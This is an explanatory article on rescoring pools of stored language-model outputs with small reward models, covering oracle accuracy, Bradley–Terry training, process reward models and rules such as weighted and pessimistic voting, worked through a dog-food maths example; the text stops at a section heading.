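# Rescoring Stored Model Outputs with Small Reward Models

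## What rescoring stored outputs involves

A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on the same prompt can give different outputs. In rescoring, someone samples the model many times, stores all the outputs, and later uses a separate learned model to score each one. The scores help to pick the best output or to rank outputs that tied on a cruder test. Rescoring generates no new text and doesn't change the scoring model.

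The model that produced the outputs is the *generator*, and its stored outputs for one prompt form a *pool*. A *checker* grades an output by rule, for instance by comparing its final answer with a known one or running a program against tests. *Poolwise* (2026) defines a *reward model* as a learned model that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. That number should track quality or correctness. Because a reward model doesn't need the answer key or test suite that a checker does, it is useful on problems whose answers nobody has yet, but its number can be wrong. A reward model can also be far smaller than the generator. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a 400-million-parameter scorer running over pools of 100 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

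### One problem, eight solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. One problem is to work out how much food a kennel needs each week for three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and two Bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms a day each. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, for a total of 21 kilograms a day, so the correct answer is 147 kilograms. Two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, given one try each, answered 49 and 56.

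Suppose a generator gets eight tries. The pool below and its scores are made up, but the wrong answers are the two that the GPT-3 models gave.

| Output | Working | Final answer | Checker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 + 6 = 21 a day, times 7 | 147 | pass | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5 × 7 + 3 × 7, as if there were one dog of each breed | 56 | fail | 0.48 |
| 3 | same slip as output 2, worded differently | 56 | fail | 0.40 |
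| 4 | 105 a week for the Shepherds + 42 for the Bulldogs | 147 | pass | 0.74 |
| 5 | same slip as output 2, worded differently | 56 | fail | 0.62 |
| 6 | 5 × 7 + 2 × 7 | 49 | fail | 0.08 |
| 7 | 3 dogs × 7 days = 21, times 7 again | 147 | pass | 0.35 |
| 8 | same slip as output 2, worded differently | 56 | fail | 0.22 |

The first step is sampling, in which a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero, the generator always takes the most likely token, so eight runs would give nearly the same text. Cobbe and colleagues therefore used a temperature of zero for single guesses and 0.7 for sets of 100. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 solutions at a temperature of 0.6 for each problem from the AIME, an American high-school competition. Their generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,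 an open model with 32 billion parameters. Smaller pools are also common. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, compares maths reward models on pools of eight.

The reward model scores each stored output, giving the numbers in the last column. The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-N, which returns the output with the highest score, here output 1. Best-of-N depends only on the order of scores within a pool. *Poolwise* points out that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt changes no best-of-N choice, so a score of 0.6 on the kennel problem need not mean the same thing as 0.6 on another problem. Other selection rules count votes as well as scores, and they can return a different answer. A plain majority vote on this pool returns 56.

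The scores can also be used to re-grade outputs rather than select among them. The checker passes outputs 1, 4 and 7 alike, although output 7 multiplies dogs by days and reaches 147 by luck. The reward model's scores distinguish them. Such cases also occur in real pools. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and one of their five hand-picked examples is such a solution, to which their scoring model gave a low score.

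### What the record has to hold

*V-STaR* (2024) trains scoring models on a generator's own attempts. It stores each attempt as a triple of the problem, the candidate solution and a label for whether the solution is correct. For rescoring, it is useful to keep four things.

Each stored record needs the prompt, because the reward model takes the prompt and the output together. It also needs the full text of the output so that any scorer can be run on it, since different scorers use different parts. Montgomery and colleagues, for example, remove the long private reasoning that their generator writes before its solution and pass on only the solution. Their scorer could not be run on a record that kept just the last line. The final answer should have its own field, because voting rules group outputs by answer, and extracting an answer from free text is error-prone unless the prompt fixes a format.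 The record should also include the checker's grade, where one exists. The grade isn't needed to compute a score, but it is needed to measure how good the scores are and to find the pools in which every output got the same grade.

Recording where everything came from saves trouble later. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) tags each compared number by its benchmark, task set, baseline, label source and generator, and never puts numbers with different tags in the same table.

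Stored pools can also be reused. Montgomery and colleagues averaged accuracy over 1,000 random subsets of a given size from each pool, so they got figures for many pool sizes from one round of sampling. When several selection methods run on the same frozen pool, differences in their results cannot be due to one method getting better samples by chance.

### Training signal, guide, or scorer of finished work

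Reward models have other jobs, and results from those jobs do not carry over automatically.

The best-known use of a reward model is as a training signal. The reward model scores the generator's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights towards higher scores. *GRAM-R²* (2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as the standard case. A reward model can also steer the generator during generation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes beam search, in which the scorer rates partial solutions at each step and only the top few continue. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scores partial outputs in this way with reward models that range from 66 million to 7 billion parameters. The remaining use is rescoring, in which the reward model scores the outputs only after all of them are complete.

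Training a generator, guiding generation and rescoring stored outputs differ in how much the reward model affects the texts it scores. Pan and colleagues explain that a generator in training moves steadily away from the texts the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that guides generation determines which texts get produced by scoring partial texts. When it rescores a stored pool, it has no influence on what the pool contains. Its errors can still do harm, because picking the highest score favours outputs whose scores are too high, but the generator has had no chance to learn to exploit those errors.

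One scoring function can fill several of these roles. *CellFluxRL* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of cell microscope images using a set of biological scoring functions, then used the same functions to choose the best of N finished images.

Rescoring still counts as rescoring when the scores are used to select training data for the generator. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) examines pipelines in which an existing reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B for maths and code) scores a pool of candidates, and the top ones become fine-tuning data for the next round. Pan and colleagues describe a related method, RS-DPO, which samples several responses per prompt and keeps pairs with a large enough gap in score. Both methods update the generator while the reward model stays fixed.

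### The ceiling on selection

However good the scorer, it can only return something that is in the pool. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, state this exactly. Let $Y_x(c)$ be 1 if output $c$ is correct for prompt $x$ and 0 if it is not, and let

$$H(x) = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{pool}} Y_x(c),$$

which is 1 when the pool holds at least one correct output. *Oracle accuracy* is the average of $H(x)$ over prompts. It is the accuracy of an imaginary selector that always finds a correct output if there is one. Any real selector returns some member $\hat{c}$ of the pool, so $Y_x(\hat{c}) \le H(x)$ on every prompt, and averaging both sides gives an accuracy no higher than oracle accuracy. The argument does not require the samples to be independent or the scorer to be of any particular kind. For the kennel problem $H(x)$ is 1. Delete outputs 1, 4 and 7 and it is 0, and the best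 scorer in the world would then return a wrong answer.

The possible gain from selection varies widely. Hu sampled five programs per problem from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The first sample was correct 72.3% of the time and oracle accuracy was 84.1%, so no selector could add more than 11.7 percentage points. Selecting by the problems' public tests reached 80.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, a selector could add at most 3 points, because all five outputs gave the same answer in 88% of the pools. Oracle accuracy itself can also be low. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reranks eight solutions from a Llama base model on logical reasoning, and its oracle accuracy ranges from 95% on one dataset to 60% on another, where four in ten pools contain no correct solution.

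A selector can also replace a correct first sample with a wrong one. Hu had a language model from the generator's own family choose the outputs over 2,888 attempts. It fixed 199 wrong first samples and replaced 98 correct ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 3.5 points. Enlarging the pool does not prevent such losses. Adding outputs can never lower oracle accuracy, but *RGDT-Bench* (2026) observes that a learned scorer may score a new wrong output above the correct one it had been choosing.

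When quality is a matter of degree, the oracle picks the best output. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle picks the 0.90 response. If a scorer gives all four the same score, the pick is random and its average quality is about 0.74.

Oracle accuracy overstates a generator's ability whenever answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, eight blind guesses include the right letter 90% of the time ($1 - 0.75^8$), and output 7 above would count as a success even if it were the only one in its pool. Oracle accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy of selection by final answer, but a poor estimate of how often the generator could solve the problem without guessing.

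Getting a better answer than the best stored candidate requires generating new outputs. Tomihari and Ichikawa do this by giving the model criticisms of its stored candidates and asking for repaired versions. This yielded correct programs on some LiveCodeBench problems where all five original candidates had failed, but it requires more compute for generation.

### Groups and advantages

Much current training of language models already produces pools as a by-product, and it comes with two terms of its own. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, the generator writes several outputs for each prompt. These outputs are the *group*. The *advantage* of an output measures how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual form, which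 also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets $R_i$ to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise when a checker supplies the reward. If the kennel pool is treated as a group, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The five wrong outputs each get an advantage of about −0.77, and the three correct ones each get about +1.29, so the lucky output 7 gets as much credit as output 1.

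If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every numerator would be zero. *RePO* (2025) notes that every advantage would then be zero too. *Re³Rank* (2026) found identical rewards in 73% of groups of eight in one set-up with Qwen3-4B.

### Earlier reranking

Rescoring is older than large language models. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, applied it to parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, and credited Collins (2000) with similar earlier work. Their parser listed up to 50 candidate structures per sentence. A second model scored each candidate as a weighted sum of more than a million features, such as how often a phrase headed by "eat" had a complement headed by "pizza", and selected the one with the highest score. On the standard test set, the parser's own first choice had an f-score (a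 measure of overlap with the human annotation) of 89.7%. Reranking raised this to 91.0%, while the oracle choice, the best candidate in each list, would have reached 96.8%. The reranker therefore achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain, but Charniak and Johnson still regarded the result as a considerable improvement.

Cobbe and colleagues applied the method to maths word problems in 2021. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the top one became the answer. With a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each, this slightly beat a single answer from a fine-tuned model of 175 billion. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspected that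 the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample, 83% by consensus among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function reranked 1,000. Some of the gain from 83% to 93% may be due to the larger pool and not to the scorer.

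## How a small reward model scores a finished output

Most small reward models are language models with the final layer replaced. A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each one using information from the tokens before it. A final layer turns the last vector into one number for every entry in the vocabulary, and those numbers set the probabilities of the next token. A *discriminative* scorer keeps the stack but replaces the final layer with a scalar head, a small network that outputs a single number.

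Output 4 of the kennel pool adds 105 kilograms a week for the Shepherds to 42 for the Bulldogs and answers 147. The scorer takes the problem followed by this solution as one text, which it can process in a single forward pass because all the tokens already exist. The generator needed one pass for every token it wrote, because each token depends on those before it. Only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole text, so scorers usually use that one, and the head maps it to a number such as 1.05. Montgomery and colleagues estimate their scorer's computing work by treating it as a language model with a one-entry vocabulary and a one-token output.

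The raw number can be negative or larger than 1. The logistic function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of outputs. For output 4, it turns 1.05 into the 0.74 shown in the kennel table.

### Learning from pairs

A new scalar head outputs meaningless numbers until someone trains it. The usual training method compares outputs two at a time, using a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If output $i$ has raw score $r_i$ and output $j$ has raw score $r_j$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that $i$ is the better one at $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. When $i$ is known to be correct and $j$ incorrect, the loss for the pair is

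$$-\log \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

which is near zero when the correct output scores far above the incorrect one and grows as the order reverses.

In the kennel pool, output 4 is correct with a raw score of 1.05, and output 5 is wrong with a raw score of 0.49. The difference is 0.56, so the model gives output 4 a 64% chance of being the better one, and the loss is 0.45. Output 7 reached 147 by luck and has a raw score of −0.62. When it is paired with output 5, the difference is −1.11, so the model gives output 7 only a 25% chance of being the better one, and the loss rises to 1.39. The training step pushes the two scores of a pair in opposite directions, in proportion to one minus the probability, so it pushes about twice as hard on the second pair (0.75 against 0.36). This push is unhelpful because a label based on the final answer alone counts output 7 as correct, so training raises the score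 of a solution that multiplies dogs by days.

Montgomery and colleagues apply this loss to every pair of one correct and one incorrect output in a group. They average it over the pairs and add a penalty on large scores. With $C$ for the set of correct outputs, $W$ for the set of wrong ones and $m$ for the number of outputs, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c \in C,\; w \in W} \bigl[-\log \sigma(r_c - r_w)\bigr] \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k^2.$$

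The kennel pool would supply 15 pairs, since each of its three correct outputs is paired with each of its five wrong ones. The first term of the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so without the second term the scores could drift. For example, adding 10 to both scores in the first pair above leaves the Bradley–Terry loss at 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value they used, the same shift raises the second term from 0.003 to 0.58, which keeps scores close to zero. Scores still aren't comparable between problems, because each pair contains two answers to the same problem.

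### One training run in detail

Montgomery and colleagues trained their scorer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a two-layer head that outputs a single score. They drew 32,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from Chinese school exams to olympiads, and excluded any problem that closely resembled one in their test sets. For each problem they took one response from each of ten models: DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models distilled from it, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and two releases of QwQ-32B. The program Math-Verify then graded each response's final answer against the reference answer.

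Montgomery and colleagues removed the models' private reasoning from the texts used for both training and scoring. To test this choice, they trained a second scorer with the reasoning left in. It selected less accurately under all three selection rules they tried, and they concluded that the reasoning adds more noise than signal. The test used a single 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, so a larger one might still be able to use the reasoning.

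They also discarded every problem on which the ten answers were all correct or all incorrect, because such problems contain "no learnable signal". For these problems, either $C$ or $W$ in the loss above is empty, so there are no pairs to compare. They trained the model for one pass over the remaining 11,420 groups, a little over a third of the original problems, on four A100 graphics processors. The average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers widened during training. On AIME 2025, the top-scored of 32 answers was correct 60.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for a single sample.

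Training discarded the problems with uniform-reward groups, so it never compared outputs within such a group, which matters for anyone who wants to use the scorer on one. Even in mixed groups, the loss compares correct outputs only with incorrect ones. If two correct outputs are compared with the same incorrect ones, the loss raises the lower score more strongly, so it tends to draw the scores of correct outputs together. The scorer will still put eight correct outputs in some order, but that order is a by-product of learning to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The validation data could not test this order, because Montgomery and colleagues removed uniform groups there too. Only 147 of the 250 validation problems gave a mixed group when the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation answered each one 32 times.

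The ten-model design also differs from how the scorer is used. In training, the answers to a problem come from models of very different strength, so a scorer could get some comparisons right by recognising the style of a stronger model. In a stored pool, every output comes from the same generator, so that cue is missing. Montgomery and colleagues do not measure how much of the training signal came from style.

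### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, instead of giving the whole solution one number as the scorer above does. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes the common discriminative version as a classifier that reads a solution up to a given step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. The model can still score every step in a single pass, because the head can read a score at a marker placed after each step. Training it requires labels for individual steps, which usually come from human annotators or from many extra samples.

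Choosing among finished outputs requires combining each output's step scores into one number. The three simplest rules are to take the minimum, the mean or the last score. Each rule can select a different solution, as these made-up scores for three solutions show.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 | **0.90** |
| B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.63 | 0.60 |
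| C | 0.95, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.80 |

The minimum scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* uses it for logical reasoning, where one unsupported step undermines everything that follows. Its training data come from symbolic proofs in which a program inserts one error and recomputes the later steps from the false result. Every step from the error onwards counts as wrong, which fits the use of the minimum. With 20,000 such examples, a Llama-3.1-8B scorer picked the right answer from eight candidates 59.1% of the time, averaged over seven datasets, up from 52.8% without that training. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so long solutions are at a disadvantage. The mean, by contrast, can stay high despite a bad step. For example, nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 average 0.83.

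Both rules penalise a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it, as reasoning models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a scorer for which the last score is the natural choice. It estimates two probabilities at each step $t$: that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then ($\alpha_t$), and that it repairs reasoning that already contained an error ($\beta_t$). The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

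$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the first step has a 5% chance of breaking the argument, so $p_1 = 0.95$. The second step probably contains an error ($\alpha_2 = 0.8$, $\beta_2 = 0.1$), so $p_2$ drops to about 0.20. The third step probably fixes it ($\alpha_3 = 0.05$, $\beta_3 = 0.7$), so $p_3$ rises to 0.75. This is the last score, while the minimum is 0.20. If repair were impossible, the last score would be 0.18.

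Modelling repair helped only a little in selecting finished answers. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way and used it to pick from pools of 8 to 128 answers by six generators on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Average accuracy was 74.4%, against 64.4% for a single sample, and fell to 73.6% when they fixed the repair probability at zero. Although the formula includes the previous step's score, $p_{t-1}$, the trained model usually gave it little weight. That weight is $1 - \alpha_t - \beta_t$, and its median was 0.09, so at a typical step the score depended mostly on the latest break and repair estimates.

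Their comparison of training labels provides more evidence on whether step scoring is worthwhile. A version trained only on whether each solution was correct reached 74.2%, almost the same as the full method. A version trained only on step labels reached 72.0%. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the solution-level version scored 56.2 and the full method 65.8. Step labels therefore help locate errors, but labels on whole solutions were nearly enough for choosing among finished solutions.

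Step labels can even mislead a scorer. Gan and colleagues also tested a conventional step scorer, trained on part of PRM800K (a large set of human step labels), on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The answers it picked were correct 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a single sample and 62.4% for answers picked by a scorer trained only on outcomes. One plausible reason is that the PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, so the labels contain little about solutions that go wrong and recover.

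### Scorers that write a critique first

A scorer can also keep the word-prediction layer and express its judgement in words. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* does this in the simplest way, by asking whether a step is valid and comparing the model's scores for the words "true" and "false". A *generative* scorer writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict.

Khalifa and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models are poor at critiquing solutions unless they are trained for it. Changing a few words of the instruction could move accuracy scores by 3 to 4 points, and many critiques ended without a usable verdict because the model tried to solve the problem itself or repeated itself until it reached its length limit. They then fine-tuned models of several sizes on 1,000 critiques by QwQ-32B-Preview whose verdict on every step matched the human labels in PRM800K. The smallest model,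 with 1.5 billion parameters, gained over 70 points on the harder parts of ProcessBench. The 14-billion-parameter model beat a discriminative scorer built on the same base model, although the critiques contain only about 8,000 step labels and the discriminative scorers in the comparison were trained on 712,000.

This method needs far fewer labels but more computation to score each output, since a typical critique is 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long and a discriminative scorer doesn't write one. The clearest published advantage of the 1.5-billion-parameter version is in guided search rather than in scoring finished outputs.

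Another problem with generative scorers is that grading on a written scale can produce ties. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer that first writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone, then assesses each output against that list and gives a mark from 0 to 10 in half points. That allows 21 different marks, so a pool of 32 outputs must contain ties. Hu and colleagues also tried steps of 0.1, but the marks then often didn't follow from the reasons in the critique.

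To reduce ties, Hu and colleagues grade each output several times and average the marks. Averaging two marks gives 41 possible scores, in steps of a quarter point, and averaging four gives 81, in steps of an eighth. On RM-Bench, which tests whether scorers prefer better content over better style, accuracy rose from 79.8% with one mark to 81.9% with two and 83.2% with four. On PPE Correctness, which draws on maths, code and other tasks with checkable answers, it rose from 69.7% to 73.1% and 75.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer ties, and the gains were largest on benchmarks that make no allowance for ties. Averaging must also have removed some noise. When the scorer graded the same output four times with fresh criteria each time, the marks had a variance of 0.44, or a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a point, which is larger than a half-point lead from a single grading.

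Much of this noise comes from the criteria. With one fixed list of criteria, the variance fell to 0.18. In a separate test with the much larger Qwen3-Max, using one list for all the outputs to a prompt beat using a new list for each output by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two outputs per prompt, 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. This is convenient for a stored pool, because one list can be used for every output.

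A discriminative scorer rarely produces ties because its scores have many decimal places. This makes outputs easy to rank but can give a false impression of precision. An output scored 0.7412 ranks above one scored 0.7409, and nothing in the scores indicates that this order may be meaningless.

### How small a scorer can be

A scorer can be a tiny fraction of a language model's size if another model processes the text first. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) built rankers with between 1 million and 30 million parameters for tasks where the best output is closest to what a particular person would write. Their nine datasets cover headlines, paper titles, tweets, answers to personal questions, and explanations of why a product or place suits someone.

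The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has already processed the text that the ranker must judge. The ranker takes the generator's final-layer vector, which has 3,584 numbers, at the last token of each of three texts: the task, a profile of the user, and the candidate output. It joins the three vectors and passes them through a plain three-layer network with a hidden width of 256, which outputs the score. This default version has 2.8 million parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer. All users share the same parameters.

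For training, Ma and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per prompt and used ROUGE-L to measure how closely each one matched the text the user wrote. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The ranker learned to predict this score, rescaled within each pool. Five other losses, including Bradley–Terry, gave similar results, differing by at most 0.012 ROUGE-L on any dataset.

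For comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each dataset. When choosing from 64 outputs, the 30-million-parameter ranker achieved between 45% (tweets) and 94% (Amazon products) of the larger model's gain over a single sample. Ranker size made almost no difference, with scores varying by at most 0.006 between 1 million and 30 million parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the ranker, which trained on all 64 outputs per prompt for 15 epochs, while on most datasets the larger model trained on eight outputs per prompt for one epoch.

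General-purpose reward models did much worse. Ma and colleagues tested four, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and gave them the same user profile in the prompt. On the three question-answering datasets, all four did no better with 64 outputs to choose from than with one. On paper titles, InternLM2-7B-Reward's ROUGE-L score was 0.038 lower with 64 outputs than with one. Some of the models improved with larger pools, but only on product and place recommendations. The best of the four on each dataset captured at most 23% of the gap between a single sample and the oracle choice, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. Ma and colleagues explain that these models reward general quality, so every extra candidate is another chance to pick a text that reads well but does not resemble the user's own.

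The results give limited evidence that the "personalised" ranker learned individual users' tastes. On the recommendation datasets, Ma and colleagues replaced each user's profile data with another user's, and the quality of the ranker's choices changed by at most 0.0008 ROUGE-L. The generator had already used the profile to write the candidates, and the ranker seems mainly to have learned what the reference texts in a dataset look like. Ma and colleagues also trained the ranker on the same measure they used to evaluate it. Its choices still scored higher than those of the four general models on BLEU, a different measure of word overlap, but no human readers compared the outputs.

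These rankers do not show that a few million parameters are enough to check mathematics. Gan and colleagues found that their maths scorer improved steadily as its underlying model grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the personalised ranker, a 7-billion-parameter model processes the text regardless of the final network's size, which may be why that size mattered so little.

The ranker's speed depends on reusing the generator's vectors. Excluding the time to compute those vectors, the 2.8-million-parameter version scored 64 outputs in 0.098 milliseconds on one RTX A6000 graphics processor, while the four general reward models took an average of 2.4 seconds. The software Ma and colleagues used did not save the vectors during generation, so they ran the texts through the 7-billion-parameter model again, at about 2.1 milliseconds per output. Including that pass, the ranker was 18 times faster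 than the reward models instead of about 24,000 times, and part of the remaining lead came from more efficient software. Getting the full speed on a stored pool requires saving each output's vector with its text, which takes about 7 kilobytes per output at two bytes per number. This is possible only if the generator exposes its internal vectors, which rules out services that return only text.

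## How scores are turned into a choice

Different selection rules can choose different answers from the same scored pool. In a made-up pool of six outputs, one gives answer A and scores 0.95, three give answer B and score 0.2 each, and two give answer C and score 0.7 and 0.6. In the formulas below, $N$ is the size of the pool, $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $a_i$ is its final answer, and $n_a$ is the number of outputs that give answer $a$.

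### The rules on one pool

Best-of-N returns the answer of the single highest-scoring output:

$$a^* = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i r_i.$$

Here it picks A. Majority vote ignores the scores and returns $\arg\max_a n_a$, the answer that the most outputs give, even if they are less than half of the pool. In this case, majority vote picks B. It needs no reward model, so it is the baseline that a scorer has to beat.

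Weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i.$$

An answer's total is its number of votes times its average score. The totals are 0.95 for A, 0.60 for B and 1.30 for C, so C wins. An answer with fewer votes can win only if its average score is higher by a larger factor than its vote count is lower. C beats B because its average score is 3.25 times B's, while B has only 1.5 times as many votes.

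Weighted voting depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the best-of-N choice, but the totals become 1.95, 3.60 and 3.30, and B wins the weighted vote. Raw scores can be negative, and a vote with a negative score lowers its answer's total. Undoing the logistic function on the six scores gives totals of about 2.94 for A, −4.16 for B and 1.25 for C, so A wins. Mapping raw scores to positive numbers before adding them is safer.

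Pessimistic selection, which Montgomery and colleagues take from work by Shi and Jin, starts from the mean score of each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few supporters:

$$\arg\max_a \Bigl[\, \bar r_a - \frac{\alpha \ln N}{1+n_a} \,\Bigr].$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the mean score of the outputs that give answer $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 0$, the answer with the highest mean score wins. As $\alpha$ grows, the penalty outweighs the scores and the rule turns into majority vote. The table gives the quantities each rule compares, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for pessimistic selection and the winner in bold.

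| Answer | Highest score | Votes | Total score | Mean score | Penalty | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.95** | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| B | 0.20 | **3** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.70 | 2 | **1.30** | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Pessimistic selection picks A, even though only one output supports it. A's penalty is 0.15 larger than C's, but its mean score is 0.30 higher. The choice changes to C once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.0, and to B above about 3.0.

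The rule is much stricter in larger pools because the penalty contains $\ln N$. With 32 outputs and $\alpha$ still at 0.5, an answer with one supporter loses 0.87, so it ends with 0.13 even if its mean score is a perfect 1. An answer with 16 supporters loses only 0.10 and would beat that result with any mean score above 0.24.

Montgomery and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.5$ on their validation problems, where accuracy peaked near that value for pools of 4 to 32. Shi and Jin used 0.1 with Heimdall, a much larger scorer that writes out its reasoning. Montgomery and colleagues consider the lower value sensible because a better scorer needs less correction from the vote. A value tuned for one scorer may also be wrong for another if their scores are on different scales, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\alpha$.

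Some reward models take a prompt and two outputs and return the better output, instead of scoring each one separately. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use such a model to choose from a pool by sequential comparison. They shuffle the outputs, compare the first two, and then compare the winner so far with each remaining output in turn. This takes $N-1$ comparisons, or five for the pool of six. If every comparison agreed with the scores above, A would win in any order.

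When verdicts are imperfect, the order of the list affects which output is chosen. Suppose the best of six outputs wins each comparison with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If it comes first, it has to win five times in a row, which happens 59% of the time, but if it comes last, it has to win only once. Averaged over random orders, it is chosen 71% of the time. Comparing all 15 pairs and counting wins would reduce the effect of one bad verdict, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the pool size.

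### How accurate the rules are

Montgomery and colleagues compared best-of-N, majority vote, weighted vote and pessimistic selection on the same pools from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, using their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. Besides the AIME, they used LiveBench Math and the science questions of GPQA, with 64 solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each rule chose from random draws of 32 solutions.

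| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | **85.6** | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic selection | 85.5 | **69.1** | **67.8** | **65.6** |

On AIME 2025, best-of-N scored 8.9 points higher than a single sample, while majority vote, which needs no scorer, scored 14.7 points higher. Weighting the votes by the scores used for best-of-N added 2.2 points to majority vote, and combining the scores with the vote through pessimistic selection added 2.5. Best-of-N beat majority vote only on GPQA, by 0.4 points.

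The gains from combining scores and votes are small, and less certain than their 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.6 points suggest. The intervals account for variation in which 32 solutions were drawn, but not in which problems were on the exam. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. Both combined rules beat majority vote on all four benchmarks. On AIME problems, they did so with generators of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, they led by 2.2 to 5.6 points for pools of 2 to 128 solutions. With only four solutions, they raised accuracy from 66.8% to 79.7%, 3.7 points above majority vote. Since scoring takes little compute compared with generation, even a gain of this size can be worthwhile.

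### Why the scorer loses alone and helps in combination

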